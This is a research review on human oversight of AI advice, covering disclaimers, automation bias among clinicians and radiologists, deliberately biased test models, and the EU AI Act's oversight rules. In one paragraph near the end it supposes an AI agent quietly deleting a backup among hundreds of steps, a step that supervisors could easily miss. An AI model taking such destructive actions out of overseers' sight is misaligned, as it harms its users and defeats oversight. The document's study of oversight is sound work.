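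However, the evidence for the improvement on logic is weak. Bo and colleagues found a significant rise in the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted (p = .04), but this result comes from two questions and about 100 people per group. Treating the judgements as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 37 points for the gain in discrimination. Each person also saw the disclaimer only four times, whereas a chatbot's notice appears constantly. Bo and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore constant warnings, an effect called alarm fatigue.

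*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in people's judgements of accuracy. The researchers showed 419 people genuine answers from GPT-3.5, along with subtly and blatantly false versions that they had asked it to write. Half also saw a notice that the responses might contain inaccurate information.

The notice made people slightly more discerning. It barely changed their ratings of genuine answers (4.00 out of 5, compared with 3.98 without it), but lowered their ratings of subtle falsehoods from 3.29 to 3.13 and of blatant ones from 2.56 to 2.30. Even with the notice, people recognised only 32% of the subtle falsehoods, up from 25%, and they were no less willing to like or share false answers. Invented falsehoods may also be easier to spot than a current model's real mistakes.

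These results suggest that a disclaimer helps when readers can judge the content for themselves, and that otherwise it may only make them hesitate. They don't support the fear that every disclaimer makes readers distrust content indiscriminately. But warnings can cause misplaced distrust. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

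### Testing explanations and risk messages together

Researchers have mostly tested explanations and risk messages in separate experiments, with different tasks and measures. A better test would give everyone the same chatbot and randomly assign them to see explanations, a risk message, both or neither. All four groups would also see the usual notice, since most real users already do.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which four groups received an AI's overall advice alone, or with explanations, separate advice for each type of input, or both. People used the advice appropriately in 61.8% of cases with neither addition and 66.9% with both. The share rose because people followed the AI more often, and it was right 75% of the time. They were no better at recognising wrong advice.

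When the AI is usually right, an experiment that scores only accuracy will make a warning that merely increases wariness look harmful. Researchers should therefore report separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, along with $d'$, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, and $c$, which measures their overall tendency to accept or reject answers.

Combining explanations with a disclaimer could also make users' trust and acceptance rates look well calibrated only because two opposite biases nearly cancelled out. In the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 points and of wrong ones by about 7. In the jar task, the disclaimer lowered acceptance of right answers by 6 points and of wrong ones by 8. If these effects simply added up, people who received both would accept 3 points more right answers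 and 1 point fewer wrong ones than people who received neither.

The risk message should come from interviews with users and cover all five parts of risk knowledge. Participants who don't receive it should spend the same time on cards about an unrelated topic, which would avoid the main weakness in the baseline comparison by Zhou and colleagues. Participants should be able to check the answers to some questions but not others, to test whether warnings improve discernment only when checking is possible.

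Participants would then estimate how likely the chatbot is to answer new questions correctly, as in the test proposed for explanations alone. Half the questions should be of kinds the message mentions, and half of kinds it leaves out but on which the chatbot is also weak. Both halves should also include questions the chatbot usually answers correctly. If the message improves predictions only for the kinds it names, participants have learned a useful list of the chatbot's weaknesses. If it also improves predictions for the other kinds, they have learned something about what makes the chatbot fail. A second session several weeks later would show whether either kind of knowledge lasts.

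The hardest result to detect would be an interaction, in which explanations help more or less when people have also read the risk message. If individual discrimination scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the experiment would need about 125 people per group, or 500 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 10 points. Zhou and colleagues also had a final sample of 500 when they measured trust.

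## Whether trained operators do better than lay users

Most experiments so far have recruited novices. Professionals who use AI at work should have an advantage, because they already know how to make the decision themselves. A radiologist can check an AI's reading of a scan with much less effort than a patient can. If people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefit, she should accept fewer wrong readings. Hospitals and lawmakers count on this advantage when they put a trained person in charge of an AI system.

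Professionals may also show automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of expertise, but it averaged over very different tasks. Medical studies test the question more directly.

### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in *JAMA* with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients whose breathing had failed, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease were as causes. They assessed two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate AI model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the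 clinicians also saw a saliency map over the X-ray.

The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time when working alone. The table shows how much each model changed their accuracy from that baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Without explanations (95% interval) | With explanations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

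With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by only about 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have done nothing or undone more than half of the damage. They don't seem to have made the biased advice more persuasive, contrary to the strongest version of the sceptical view.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives an example in which the saliency map for a patient without pneumonia highlights signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, although the clinicians had the medical knowledge to see that something was wrong. According to Jabbour, clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A doctor could miss the warning by taking a coloured patch to mean "there is disease here" when it means "this part influenced the model".

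Explanations have added little in other studies of specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, but the further gain was not statistically significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced their choices, but listing the features behind each suggestion did not increase that influence. More experienced doctors were neither more nor less affected, and how useful doctors said the explanations were did not match how much the explanations had swayed them.

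### Experience among radiologists

More experience helps when the AI is wrong. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast scans. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Discrimination (at least) |
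|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | −1 point |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 6 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28 points |

The last column is a minimum, because a radiologist who gave a wrong rating after a wrong suggestion may not have chosen the AI's category. Even so, the very experienced radiologists were much better at resisting wrong suggestions, though they still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with one.

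Nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors the AI caused. Some of the 12 scans may have been hard for everyone. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have led participants to trust the system too much.

A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy could easily miss the value of experience. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the radiologists behaved as they did in the experiment, the very experienced would be correct on about 80% of scans and the inexperienced on about 77%. That difference is under 4 points, but the gap on scans the AI got wrong was about 26 points.

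Bad advice may also stop experts from using their skills, because it can lead them to look away from a tumour they would have recognised. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade news report, describes a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that the radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at these cases less closely.

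Experiments like these contain far more wrong suggestions than a good system would make. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening or screening with AI support. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). Professionals can benefit a great deal from an accurate system despite automation bias, but these results do not show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

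### Clinicians and laypeople on the same task

Few experiments compare trained and untrained people directly. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared 438 clinicians with 516 lay people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described the man as Black or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

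Some participants had no AI, and others had advice from GPT-2, a language model. The researchers had trained one version of the model to suggest calling the police much more often for Black or Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

The table shows how much a suggestion of police help or a flag multiplied the odds that participants called the police. A value of 1 means no effect.

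| Advice | Model | Clinicians | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Unbiased | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Recommendation | Biased | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Flag | Unbiased | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| Flag | Biased | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Clinical training gave no clear protection against biased AI recommendations. Without AI, neither clinicians nor laypeople treated Black or Muslim men measurably differently. With biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, and laypeople's were 1.55 times as high. For Muslim men, the figures were 1.49 for clinicians and 1.72 for laypeople.

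The test is somewhat unfair to clinicians, because medical training may not help much in judging from a short summary whether a stranger will become violent. The model's bias was also hard to notice, because participants would have had to compare its advice across many similar calls, and each saw only eight.

Changing recommendations to flags greatly reduced the biased model's influence. Among clinicians, the 95% intervals for the two effects do not overlap (1.81 to 4.40 for recommendations and 0.57 to 1.33 for flags). The evidence that flags also removed the racial disparity is weaker. With flags, the odds ratio for Black men was 1.12, but its interval (0.76 to 1.65) overlaps widely with the interval for recommendations (1.06 to 2.25).

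Flags also reduced the influence of good advice. The unbiased model's effect on clinicians fell from 2.74 to 1.57, so much of the benefit may come from people paying less attention to the AI in general. Clinicians may also have told good advice from bad, since they followed the unbiased flags and ignored the biased ones, but the difference is only of borderline significance. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have flagged an unreasonable number of calls, which clinicians could have noticed.

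### Newer studies of physicians

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found that physicians readily accept a chatbot's help. Fifty US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest discomfort and answered four questions about what to do. They could change their answers after they saw or asked for GPT-4's advice. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% with a white male patient and from 63% to 80% with a Black female patient.

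The physicians did not receive deliberately wrong advice, so the results don't show whether they could have recognised it. The right answer to the first question was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Only 12% of physicians chose it at first, while 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days. In a later check, the researchers found that by May 2024 newer versions of ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test too. A physician who had learned to trust GPT-4 on this question could then have seen the chatbot confirm a common mistake.

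Some physicians also asked leading questions, such as whether they were right to think a particular drug was unsafe for the patient. A physician can know medicine well without knowing that such hints can change a model's answer.

Training in how AI works might help, but Sánchez reports a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians with such training. Only a comparison with untrained physicians could show whether training reduces the problem. Vicente and Matute found that accurate beliefs about an AI's error rate did not prevent overreliance, which is another reason to doubt that training helps.

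A trial of diagnostic reasoning in the same review found the opposite problem. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors apparently lost most of the model's advantage by relying on their own judgement. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the gap between doctors and the best models is probably wider today.

### What expertise supplies

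Expertise helps professionals check a system's answers, for example by recognising a tumour or a dangerous dose, but it does not tell them how that particular system fails. This distinction helps make sense of these results. The very experienced radiologists could use their own reading of the scan to reject a wrong category, but nothing in a doctor's training would suggest that a pneumonia model had learned to detect old age.

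Working with a system for years may not reveal its faults either. Sánchez describes a hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that had an AUC of just 0.63 when independent researchers tested it. Nobody had noticed in routine use how poorly calibrated it was. Staff can see when a prediction doesn't match the patient in front of them, but they can only see a high error rate across many patients.

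It can take many cases to detect that a model makes more errors than its developer reports. Suppose a developer reports that a sepsis alarm misses 20% of cases, but at one hospital it misses 40%. A doctor there who treats ten patients with sepsis would see about four misses. Even if the developer's figure were right, she would have a 12% chance of seeing four or more, so she couldn't be confident that anything was wrong. A hospital with 200 such patients would see about 80 misses instead of 40, a difference that chance could hardly explain.

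Operators may also lose some of their ability to check an AI system's output as they use it. In a colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without a control group, so other changes may have contributed. If AI did cause the fall, long use of a system would leave its operators less able to catch its errors.

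People who supervise AI agents face a harder version of the same task. Running an agent's finished code is a good way for a programmer to check the result, but it doesn't check the hundreds of steps the agent may have taken to produce it. If one of 200 steps deleted a backup, a supervisor who inspected 20 at random would have a 10% chance of finding it. Expertise helps most if the supervisor knows which kinds of step tend to go wrong. The studies described in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* suggest that better displays may not solve this problem. The medical experiments tested advice on single decisions, so they can't show how well professionals supervise agents.

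### What the EU AI Act expects of operators

The European Union's AI Act relies on trained people to supervise the systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer of such a system (the "provider") must supply it in a form that lets human overseers understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. Other articles cover the information given to the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer"), the competence of its overseers and the explanations it owes to the people affected.

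| Article | What it relies on | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Providers giving deployers information about the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Overseers who can understand and monitor the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers choosing competent overseers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | A right to an explanation for people affected by a decision | 2 August 2026 |

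The earlier date for Articles 13, 14 and 26 applies to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. These include medical devices, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, so a mammography system would normally fall under the 2028 date.

An amendment in July 2026 set both dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change in the law to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Under the original timetable, all the rules would have applied by August 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

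The amendment did not reword the four articles, but other changes affect operators. The full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes these:

- Organisations no longer have to ensure that staff have a sufficient understanding of AI. They must take measures to support it, without guaranteeing any particular level.
- High-risk systems already in use before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.
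- When another company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must usually tell it about "known limitations and failure modes".

The last of these is close to a behaviour description, but it goes from one company to another and may never reach the person who uses the system.

The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles people to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Such an explanation can be true and still hide discrimination, as in the bank example from Martens and colleagues. It may help someone contest a decision, but they would learn little from it about how often the system errs. The amendment left the right's start date at August 2026, but the right only covers decisions based on high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how useful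 the right will be in the meantime.

The requirement to keep overseers aware of automation bias also looks weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias, and that awareness is hard to enforce. The experiments support this concern. The evidence that rewording a recommendation as a flag changed clinicians' behaviour is much stronger than any evidence so far that awareness would.

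### Whether safety should depend on operators

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, argued in 2022 that human oversight is a poor safeguard for the algorithms governments use. He examined 41 policies that required it and concluded that people are mostly unable to oversee algorithms in the way these policies assume. He thought the policies also do harm by giving a false sense of security, letting agencies adopt faulty systems, and allowing vendors and agencies to avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then submit its case to public review.

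Others also conclude that the main duties belong with developers, who can test a system on thousands of cases and change it. In the pneumonia experiment, for example, a developer who compared the biased model's predictions for patients above and below 80 would have found the fault quickly, but hundreds of clinicians with saliency maps did not reliably compensate for it.

Defenders of oversight reply that operators see local conditions that developers cannot. A nurse may know that a scan belongs to a different patient, or that the patient has refused surgery. In the chest pain study, GPT-4 had no access to the patient's heart tracing, only to a written summary of it. When a system relies on people at the scene for information about a case, those people are also best placed to notice errors in it.

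The Act makes providers, as well as operators, responsible for reducing risks. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after providers have met their other duties, such as those on accuracy and risk management. Green's criticism would still apply if those duties were weak in practice and a human's presence made the system look safe.

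The two sides mostly describe different errors, so they disagree less than it seems. Operators with enough skill and time can catch errors that show in a single case, but errors that show only across many cases need someone with the combined records. That may not be the developer, since a model can perform well in the developer's tests and badly on a particular hospital's patients. In the sepsis case, it took independent researchers to discover the poor performance. This favours Green's original proposal, which puts institutions in charge, over a simple transfer of duties to developers.

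### Evidence that would settle the dispute

An experiment could compare professionals and laypeople directly by giving both groups the same AI advice on the same cases. Some of the AI's errors would be visible in the case itself, such as an overlooked tumour. Others would come from a hidden fault, such as a tendency to overestimate the chance of pneumonia in older patients with ambiguous X-rays. Half of each group would also read a short description of the fault.

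If expertise only gives professionals the means to check for errors, they should catch more of the visible errors than laypeople do, but should need the description to catch the hidden ones. The case for oversight would then depend on giving operators that description. If professionals still accepted most of the hidden errors after reading it, Green's argument would be much stronger.

Laboratory results may not carry over to a workplace where errors are rare, so hospitals would also need to record what happens in normal use. A study would need about 90 AI errors per group to detect a difference between teams that catch 50% of them and teams that catch 30%. If the AI errs in 2% of cases, that means about 4,500 cases per group, which is feasible for a large screening programme but not for a typical experiment.

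Reviewers could use the same records to test the claim about local knowledge. Whenever operators overruled the AI, they would note whether they relied on information the system lacked, and reviewers would later judge whether the operators were right. If they were usually right when they relied on such information, removing them would make the system less safe, even if they rarely caught its other errors.
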